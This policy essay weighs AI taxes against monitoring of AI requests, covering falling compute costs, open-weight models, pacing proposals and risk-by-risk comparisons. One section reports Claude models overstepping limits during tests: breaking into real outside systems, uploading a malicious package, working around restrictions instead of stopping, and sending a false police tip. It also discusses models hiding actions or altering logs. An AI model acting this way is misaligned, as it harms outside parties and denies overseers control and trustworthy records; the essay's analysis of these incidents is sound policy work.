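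The EU's highest court has also limited governments' power to make companies store data. In 2014 it struck down a law that required telecoms companies to keep records of everybody's communications for six months to two years. Two years later, it ruled that member states couldn't require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, though later judgments allowed some exceptions, including for serious threats to national security. The records in those cases showed who contacted whom, when and from where. A law that made AI companies keep the full text of everyone's chats would be more intrusive and probably harder to defend.

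Ansari finds that the law on monitoring AI requests is less developed than the technology for doing it. An electricity tax avoids most of the privacy questions because the meter measures a whole building's electricity use without identifying its users.

### What companies owe to victims

Civil-liberties critics object that general monitoring treats everyone as a possible suspect and leaves records that others can later use for new purposes. Chat logs can be especially revealing because users explain why they are asking. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies digital surveillance, expects AI to make far more of people's lives available to the police.

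Victims have an interest in monitoring too. In May 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Florida who had repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police used the tip to identify her and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years of probation. OpenAI also alerted the FBI to a man in Brazil who had told ChatGPT he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. Brazilian authorities arrested him.

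In other cases, families say the company did too little. Relatives of people killed at Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University have sued OpenAI over its safeguards. The alleged Florida gunman had discussed a mass shooting with ChatGPT. Altman apologised for not alerting the police before the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI denies responsibility for the Florida shooting.

These cases support a duty to act on a known threat more strongly than a duty to search every conversation. When reviewers have already found a credible plan to kill a particular person, telling the police exposes one conversation and may save a life. But a duty that depends on knowledge could encourage companies to avoid looking, because a company that neither stored nor checked conversations would rarely know enough to owe anyone a warning.

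Penalties for missed threats create the opposite incentive. If a company could lose millions of dollars for failing to report one offender and nothing for reporting a harmless user, it would do best to report all of the nearly 11,000 people left after the second review to the police. A reporting duty would therefore need some check on unnecessary referrals, such as The Tyee's proposed panel of trained assessors. OpenAI says it reports users when reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but it declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many it has reported. Without that number and the outcome of each referral, outsiders can't tell how often the police receive a false alarm.

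## Cheaper computation and models that run outside any provider

Levies and monitoring both work best while AI is costly to run and a few companies provide it. But the cost of using a model for a given task is falling quickly, which weakens the effect of a levy. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider collects a tax or keeps a log.

### How fast costs are falling

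The price of a token is the easiest cost to observe. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Prices for the most powerful models show almost no steady decline, because models that reason at length before answering cost far more per token.

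Token prices can mislead because newer models often use more tokens for the same task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured the cost of reaching a given test score by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token at the time. It found that this cost fell five- to tenfold a year. On a test of graduate-level science, the cost fell about 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

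Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition. To isolate the effect of better software, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which carry little markup because any company can offer them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold per year. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, but it doubted that the fastest declines would last.

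Training is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies often don't disclose training compute and models soon get nearly perfect scores on the tests used to compare them.

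### How much time a levy buys

Suppose a task costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of k each year. After T years it costs C/kᵀ, and a tax at rate t raises that to (1 + t)C/kᵀ. The taxed price comes down to today's untaxed price when kᵀ = 1 + t, so the levy delays that price by

T = ln(1 + t) / ln(k) years.

| Levy | Costs halve each year (k = 2) | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 months | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |
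| 50% | 7.0 months | 4.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 100% | 12.0 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |

If the price of a task falls by a factor of k = 3 each year, Virginia's electricity tax offsets less than three days of that decline, because it adds only about 0.8% to the price of renting a $2-an-hour chip. Casar's 3% tax on receipts would offset about ten days. To keep the price from falling at all, a government would have to charge a tax of 200% after one year and 800% after two.

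In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger thezvi reached a similar conclusion when GPT-4 was a leading model. He argued that a tax on each request would at best cause a short delay, and would encourage developers to build the most powerful model possible so that each request was worth the tax. He preferred a tax on training runs that rises steeply with their size. That would discourage large models, but would also give developers a reason to improve ability by using more computation at inference.

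### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that customers pay the whole tax. In the earlier example of a chip shortage, they paid only 20% of it. In that case, a 50% levy would raise prices by about 10% and cause a delay of one month instead of four and a half.

A shortage can also make k smaller. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If better software lets each chip do more valuable work, its owner may be able to charge higher rent, so customers don't receive the full saving. A given price increase then gains more time than the table indicates.

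Lower investment could matter more than either. Suppose a 10% levy discouraged enough research and construction to reduce k from 3 to 2.5. A task that costs ten times what a buyer can afford would then become affordable after 2.6 years instead of 2.1, a delay of about six months. The levy's effect on price alone would delay it by about one month. But the reduction in k is a guess, and a levy in one country would do little to slow software research elsewhere.

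Falling costs don't necessarily reduce tax revenue. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing new models stayed flat or rose, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A levy could therefore raise a lot of money even though it barely delays when a particular ability becomes cheap.

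### How far behind open-weight models are

The best model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best one on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

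The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored slightly above a closed model from March and slightly below one from April, though some of the scores came from only a few tests. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had estimated a gap of four to seven months for an earlier version of GLM, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

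Public tests may also make open models look better than they are, because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on private tests.

A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, and the safeguards that developers had trained into open models hardly hindered AISI's own tests. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because an ability monitored today may soon be available without monitoring.

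Misuse can cost little by then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. A 10% levy would have added about $100 to the cost of an attack on a browser with more than 200 million users.

Because open models trail closed ones by about three to seven months, perfect monitoring at the closed companies could keep a new ability from misusers for about that long. Real monitoring would delay them less, because some get past it. With k = 3, a levy would have to be about 32% to cause a three-month delay and 90% to cause a seven-month delay, and it would delay harmless users as well.

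Monitoring can affect the lag if it stops rivals from copying a closed model's answers. This copying, called distillation, can save a great deal of computing. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported could therefore help Chinese developers catch up despite their limited supply of chips.

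### Who uses open models, and on what

Ordinary customers are already moving to open models because they cost less. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quoted the head of the software company Kong as saying that use of open models had surged because the leading closed models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work. With a price difference that large, a token tax of a few per cent would do little to change which model customers choose.

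Most people can't run the strongest open models at home. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is at least

number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. At that compression, one such card can hold at most 64 billion parameters, with no room left for the request.

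Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that pace has continued, models that run on a home computer now have many of the abilities that only the leading companies could offer in December 2025.

Some useful models are much smaller. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without any signal. To log requests like these, a government would have to monitor people's own devices, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting a company's records.

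### Why training thresholds lose accuracy

Better training methods make a fixed compute threshold less accurate. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 would have taken 10²³ two years later. With Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year, the figure could be from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²¹. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same ability, without knowing how fast to lower it.

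A threshold based partly on cost can stop covering equally capable models as computation gets cheaper. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute cost over $100 million. A run of that size costs about $139 million at the rent of $2 per chip-hour used earlier. If rents halved, the same run would cost about $69 million, and the bill would no longer have covered it.

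Developers can also replace some training compute with inference compute, as in the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 example. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that combines many attempts at a problem and let Qwen3-4B, which has only about four billion parameters, match OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with more compute at inference. The second model would be well below the EU threshold.

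This exchange best suits people who need few answers. Suppose one answer takes 10¹⁵ FLOP from the larger model and 10¹⁸ from the smaller one. Training the smaller model saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the smaller model uses less compute in total until it has given about 99 million answers. A company with a billion users would pass that number quickly and do better to train the larger model. But someone who rents ten chips for a day, at the speeds used earlier, could get about 345 answers from the smaller model for $480. Extra computation doesn't help with every task, and a small model can catch up only so far.

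The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that inference has become the main source of AI progress. He sees its cost as a lasting burden because users pay it for every answer, while the cost of training can be spread over many uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. If Ord is right about the source of progress, training thresholds miss much of it. A levy on inference would apply to the computation that produces the ability, but only where somebody can collect it.

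Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use a threshold to select models for closer examination, and to update it regularly. Its practical advantage is that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. It also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford runs large enough to cross it. Ansari likewise considers thresholds useful for an initial check but insufficient alone.

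This defence is convincing for the first model with a new ability, which usually comes from one of the largest training runs. Regulators can then examine what the model can do. The threshold is much less useful a year or two later, when smaller models have the same ability and their developers have no duty to report them. Lowering the threshold enough to include those models would also bring in many harmless ones, and it would lose its main advantage as a filter.

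### What governments can still count

Large services still need data centres, even if they use open-weight models. A service that answers 100 million requests a day, at 10¹⁵ FLOP each, needs about 2,900 chips running constantly at 40% utilisation. With cooling, the chips draw about 4.3 megawatts. Virginia's electricity tax or a chip inspection could cover a service of this size.

A group of fraudsters sending 10,000 requests a day needs less than a third of one chip's time, so its electricity use would look like a household's. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, investigators would have to look for the fraud itself, through victims, bank transfers or phone records.

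Better software can also make a service too small to tax. If the same large service needed a third as much computing each year as the year before, it would draw about 0.5 megawatts after two years, below the one-megawatt minimum in Virginia's tax. So far, the industry is growing too fast for this to shrink the tax base. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But a service that stops growing could eventually become too small for either the tax or a chip count to cover.

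## Which risks each strategy can reach

Faivre and Cen made the fullest attempt to match AI's harms to possible taxes. They cover eight harms, from higher water bills to catastrophe, and ask mainly whether the people who cause a harm also bear its cost. Comparing taxes with monitoring requires four more questions:

- Does the harm grow with the amount of computing? If it doesn't, a levy on inputs taxes the wrong thing.
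- Do the people responsible respond to price? If they don't, a levy raises money but changes little else.
- Would the act show in an AI company's log of its customers' requests?
- Can anyone undo the harm after noticing it? If so, a refund, a ban or a court case can come later. If not, somebody has to act beforehand.

The answers in this table are rough judgements.

| Risk | Grows with compute? | Responds to price? | Shows in a log? | Can be undone? |
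|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid strain and higher local bills | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Job loss and lower payroll taxes | Loosely | Only to a very high tax | Rarely | Lost revenue yes, lost careers partly |
| Racing towards more capable models | Yes, for research computing | Little | Not in customer logs | No |
| Fraud | Little | Hardly | Often | Partly |
| Cyberattack | Little | Hardly | Often, but in pieces | Partly |
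| Biological misuse | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Loosely | Hardly | Usually | Sometimes |
| Discrimination | No | Hardly | Only across many cases | Partly |
| Loss of control inside AI companies | Loosely | No | Only in the developer's own records | Uncertain |
| Concentration of power | Partly | Little | No | With difficulty |

### Power, water and local bills

A levy is best suited to the strain on local grids, where logging what people ask a model is no help. More computing uses more electricity, operators pay attention to power costs, and most of the harm is financial, so a utility or government can compensate people for it. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills, partly because of demand from data centres, according to Faivre and Cen.

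They match this harm to a tax on electricity and water, which makes sense, but a single rate can't suit every place. If one more kilowatt-hour costs the neighbours 3 cents where the power lines are full and nothing where there is spare capacity, Virginia's 1.1 cents is too low where the lines are full and too high where they aren't. Similarly, a gallon of water does more harm when it comes from a dry region.

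Because utilities keep water cheap so that everyone can afford it, the price a data centre pays doesn't reflect scarcity. Some cooling systems save electricity by evaporating more water. A tax on electricity alone could therefore make a local water shortage worse.

### Jobs and payroll taxes

A levy is much less likely to change an employer's decision to replace staff with AI. Suppose an AI service that costs $10,000 a year does the work of an employee who earns $60,000. The employer also pays 7.65% in payroll tax, so switching would save $54,590 a year. Casar's proposed 3% tax would add $300 to the cost of the service. The tax would have to reach about 546% before switching stopped saving money.

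The levy doesn't replace much of the lost revenue either. The worker also pays 7.65%, so if they find no other job, the government loses $9,180 a year in payroll tax, plus income tax. The levy raises $300. If the employer keeps its saving as profit, the 21% federal corporate tax raises about $11,500. If competition forces the employer to cut its prices, customers get the saving, and the government would have to tax their spending to recover revenue from it.

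Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers isn't an external harm in itself, but they count its wider effects as external harms, such as weaker consumer spending, greater need for social support and lower payroll tax revenue. Lost payroll tax revenue is a disputable reason for a corrective tax, because any labour-saving machine reduces that revenue, and so does moving a factory abroad. The loss occurs because the tax code relies on wages, and the government could change that without singling out AI. Faivre and Cen themselves describe replacing the lost revenue as a non-regulatory reason for an AI tax.

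Monitoring AI use would help even less with job losses. A log might record that a model answered 10,000 customer-service questions in a week, but not whether the company had dismissed anyone or was growing and had kept all its staff.

A levy can at least pay to support people while they adjust, which may take a long time. Irwin and colleagues point to Engels' Pause, a period in Britain from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Workers eventually found jobs in the new factories, but many hand-weavers would have spent most of their working lives waiting for those jobs.

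### Racing towards more capable models

AI companies race when each develops stronger models faster than it would like because it expects its rivals to do the same. This became more urgent in 2026, as companies began to rely on AI to help build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. In November METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

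Many of the people doing this work want a way to slow it down. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter to the US government. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories ask the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argue that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they don't choose a tool. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had settled what pacing would mean.

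A levy on computing might slow AI development. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 10% levy would have cost it up to $1 billion. A company with a fixed budget would buy about 9% less computing. If its computing normally grows 2.5-fold a year, it would fall about five weeks behind schedule, according to the delay formula used earlier for prices. A year's delay would take a 150% levy. The real delay would probably be shorter, because progress also comes from better methods. Investors might also provide more money to offset the levy.

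The levy would also charge the same for an hour of computing that serves customers as for an hour that develops a stronger model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes restricting only the development work. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing for research that makes models more capable and 19% to serve customers. The proposal would cap that research at 15% and move the freed computing to other uses, including safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay very rapid AI self-improvement by a year, which they think probably wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over.

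A cap on the percentage of computing used for research also loosens as companies grow. If a company cut that share from 64% to 15% and its total computing grew 2.5-fold a year, after about 19 months it would again be using as much computing for research as before the cut. To prevent this, the government would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the limit in chip-hours.

Both versions of the cap need a record of what the chips are used for. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to publish how they divide their computing and independent auditors to check the figures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. A tax that applied only to research computing would need them too. These audits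 intrude little on privacy, since auditors sort a company's own computing by purpose and don't need to read customers' conversations.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under it, companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or a training run. A much more capable model would also go through a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before the company could use it to improve future models.

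Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. It has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much delay such measures would cause:

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
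| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, and thinks even the longer wait is too short. Häggström (2026) also considers it too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that AI might need only six more generations of Claude to reach very dangerous abilities, in which case 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

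By these rough figures, a 10% levy and a 14-day wait might cause similar delays. The levy would raise the cost of every use of AI, including drug research and translation, while the wait affects only work on stronger models. The wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before its developer relies on it. But the levy is easier to check from outside, because an outsider can calculate it from a meter, while only someone inside the company can tell which model its researchers used.

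Amodei and Lifland disagree about what should trigger a stricter limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in September Amodei was considering either a limit on research computing or a rule that blocks models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards. He now prefers the rule on abilities because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing, and warns that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is immature. A computing limit avoids those judgements, but it slows a careful company as much as a careless one. Lifland's position seems stronger for the next year or two, because auditors can already count chip-hours much more reliably than they can judge whether a model is safe. The two could also work together. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour using both computing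 caps and waiting periods, because a cap has an immediate effect and a wait has more lasting ones.

A compute threshold can still help decide which companies should face these rules. Quartz reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

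Opponents worry that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that becomes more valuable as AI takes over more research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that Chinese companies would also slow down, since they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. But Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, so he wants an agreement with China. Until there is one, the computing advantage depends largely on the chip controls, so relying on it during a slowdown would be risky if smuggling grew.

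### Fraud, cyberattack and biological misuse

Monitoring works better than a tax against customers who misuse a model. A flat tax fails when one account in 10,000 does all the harm, because it charges the harmless accounts at the same rate. AI companies have already used their logs to find and ban attackers.

Higher prices would barely deter even a scammer who uses AI on a large scale. Suppose a fraudster has a cheap model write a million messages of 300 tokens each. At 50 cents per million tokens, the messages cost $150. If one recipient in 100,000 loses $500, the scam brings in $5,000. A 3% tax adds $4.50, and only a tax of more than 3,200% would make the scam unprofitable.

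Monitoring achieves more when the damage can be repaired. If a fraud takes $10,000 a day and the AI company closes the account after three days, the victims lose $30,000, and their banks may recover some of it. After a cyberattack, an organisation can restore its systems, but it can't take back the records that thieves copied. If a model supplies the missing step in making a dangerous virus, closing the account three days later is too late. For biology, the check has to happen before the model answers, through a classifier that blocks the request, a restriction on who may use the model, or tests before release.

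Faivre and Cen reach a similar conclusion about irreversible harms. They would tax a harm near the point of use when it grows with use and customers can switch to something less harmful. When the harm begins in production and is hard to reverse, they want action upstream, close to where the developer creates it. Their example of an irreversible harm is the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards.

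Acting upstream is right, but a tax is a doubtful way to do it. For the risks of large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxes on unusually high profits. Such a tax takes money from the companies that gain most from AI, but it doesn't make releasing a dangerous model any less attractive than releasing a safe one. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that it wouldn't price particular harms. It would also collect nothing from an unprofitable AI company, however dangerous its models. Weitzman's argument for a limit when harm rises steeply is a better guide here, and it supports giving a government the power to stop a release.

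The paper mentions that a tax aimed at harms driven by profit might exempt open-weight models. That could make sense for a small developer that gives its work away, but it could make biological misuse worse, because open-weight models are the hardest to control after release.

### Vulnerable users and discrimination

Some people become more distressed or deluded during long conversations with a chatbot. The harm may grow with hours of use, but a token tax would do little to reduce use. Most consumers use a free service or pay a fixed monthly fee, so one more message costs them nothing even if the AI company owes a tax on it. A tax large enough to make companies ration messages would also cut off people who use the same service for homework or companionship.

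A log usually contains the warning signs. The provider can respond during the conversation without telling anyone else, for example by having the model end a role-play and suggest a person to call. This avoids many of the problems of police referrals, but it requires automated checks of very private conversations, and a false alarm may upset someone who only wanted to write a sad story. A levy could help indirectly. Faivre and Cen suggest that data-centre taxes could pay for a public database of mental health incidents linked to chatbots. The database would show which products do the most harm.

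Discrimination is harder to find because it rarely shows in a single decision. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. With 200 applicants of each sex, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is unlikely to be chance. With 20 of each, the standard error is about 14 points, so the same gap could easily be chance. The employer has records of the hiring decisions, while the AI company may have only the text of the applications. Neither may have recorded the applicants' sex, so an audit could require them to collect more personal data.

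Faivre and Cen object to taxing discrimination and loss of privacy partly because these harms are hard to measure. They also argue that putting a price on them suggests that some amount of violation is acceptable, and that companies would weigh the price like any other cost. This is a convincing argument against a tax, which a company can pay while lawfully carrying on. The argument doesn't apply to damages or fines, because a court imposes them after finding that a company broke the law, and the court can also order the company to stop.

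Their proposals don't follow this principle consistently. They suggest lower taxes for AI companies that score well on tests of fairness or privacy. A company that scored poorly on fairness could then keep its discriminatory product and pay the higher rate, which is the kind of bargain they object to. Requiring products to meet a minimum standard before sale would fit their principle better.

Liability is useful here because the people harmed can sue, but a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision is unlikely to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits, and that lawsuits alone can't ensure safety.

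### Loss of control inside AI companies

An AI model can cause harm before any customer uses it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

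The following month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents to be minimal. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that it took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

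Customer logging doesn't cover these cases, because the developer was running its own model. A tax doesn't help either. If the false tip took 400 tokens at $5 per million, it cost about a fifth of a cent to write, and Anthropic didn't sell those tokens. An electricity tax would have applied, but Claude's visit to the site added almost nothing to the electricity used.

Brian Slesinsky nevertheless proposed a small tax on each request as a safety measure when GPT-4 was new, to discourage people from running models in unsupervised loops. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected that a system that had escaped human control wouldn't pay, and that tax authorities work far too slowly to stop it. He also pointed out that the tax would miss companies' use of their own models. The incidents of 2026 support this last objection, since they happened during tests and internal work.

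Monitoring the developer's own use could have shortened the two-month delay. A developer can record every action its models take on outside systems, compare each one with what the task allowed, and have somebody review the differences the same day. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Removing access is more dependable than logging, because a model can't reach a police website without a connection, but many useful agents need the internet to do their work.

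A company is a poor choice as the only judge of its own tests. Everything publicly known about these incidents depends on what Anthropic found and chose to examine, so it may have missed others. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check the logs themselves. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for developers to publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them.

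Such checks would become harder if a model learned to hide its actions or alter its own records. The logs would then have to be kept on systems the model couldn't reach. In the four cases from the security tests, the models didn't try to do either, so they are weak evidence that logging would also work against a deceptive model.

### Concentration of power

AI may also give a few companies or governments too much power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that AI companies are a source of risk because they control large data centres, train the strongest models and may influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. This power depends partly on computing, but a tax on computing may strengthen it, because a company with many investors can pay a tax that would ruin a smaller rival.

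Faivre and Cen suggest a *rent tax*, which takes part of the unusually high profits that come from scarcity or market power. This suits the financial side of the problem because it taxes the gains from having few competitors. But a company that pays half of those profits in tax still has the same chips, models and users. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. If the fund held voting shares, the public would gain some control over the companies as well as money, and the politicians who appointed the fund's managers would also gain some control.

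Irwin and colleagues fear that if AI does most of the work, a state will no longer need its citizens' labour or taxes and will stop looking after them. They compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue. They exaggerate when they describe most people in those countries as desperately poor, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia, one of their examples. But their argument about incentives doesn't depend on that claim.

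Irwin and colleagues propose introducing a token tax before governments lose interest in their citizens. The tax could help countries with few chips, because the revenue would go to where people use AI. But a token tax that replaced most of a country's taxes on wages would make its government dependent on AI companies for income, which is close to the situation Irwin and colleagues want to avoid. The tax would protect citizens only if they kept enough political power to decide how the government spent the money.

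Monitoring gives AI companies and governments more direct power over people. An AI company that reads requests can learn about its competitors' plans or a politician's illness, and it can refuse service to people it dislikes. A government that obtains the same records can look for its critics. Electricity meters and national token totals are much less useful for these purposes. According to *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a commentary on Dario Amodei's policy proposals, Amodei has called for stronger privacy protections, restrictions on data brokers and safeguards around governments' use of AI. These measures would matter more if governments made logging compulsory.

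An agency could also abuse the power to block a training run. Parekh describes Amodei's combination of testing and ability limits as close to a licence to train, which an agency could use to favour one company over another. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. OpenAI's leaders, who published their own call for limits on the same day, did not specify a government role or a means of enforcement. Their approach avoids giving an agency new power, but it leaves companies to decide when their own models have become too capable.

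## Designs that join a levy to monitoring

A government can combine a levy with monitoring by charging every company by default and reducing the charge for those that let somebody check what they do. Environmental economists worked out this design for pollution that is expensive to trace, such as fertiliser washing off fields, and parts of it could work for AI.

### Paying unless you can prove otherwise

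*Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Swierzbinski, 1994) proposed that each polluter pay the highest fee unless it proves that it deserves a refund. *Regulating pollution with endogenous monitoring* (Millock, Sunding and Zilberman, 2002) made the tax depend on whether a firm has installed a monitoring device. Firms with a device pay for the pollution they cause, and the rest pay a fixed amount. California's fuel rules of 2009 worked on a similar principle, according to *Policy for the Adoption of New Environmental Monitoring Technologies* (Millock, Xabadia and Zilberman, 2012). The state assumed a cautious default value for a fuel's carbon content unless the supplier paid to have it verified.

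A firm that pays the fixed amount owes the same however much it pollutes, so the charge gives it no reason to cut back. A monitored firm saves money with every unit it avoids. The firm accepts monitoring when

F₀ > F₁ + τz + v + c,

where F₀ is the default charge, F₁ is any fixed charge that monitored firms still owe, τ is the tax per unit of pollution, z is the firm's pollution after cutting back, v is the cost of monitoring and c is the profit it loses by cutting back.

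Suppose the default charge is $100, F₁ is zero, the tax is $2 per unit and a monitor costs $15. A farm that gives up $10 of profit to cut its pollution to 20 units also pays $40 in tax and $15 for the monitor. Its total cost is $65, so it opts in. A farm that still emits 45 units would pay at least $105, so it stays out.

Some firms opt in even though monitoring doesn't reduce their pollution. If another farm already pollutes only 20 units and can't go lower, a monitor saves it $45, but society gains nothing from the $15 spent on the device. Millock and colleagues limit this waste by keeping a fixed charge on monitored firms too. They set the charge so that the last firm to opt in gains exactly as much from monitoring as society does.

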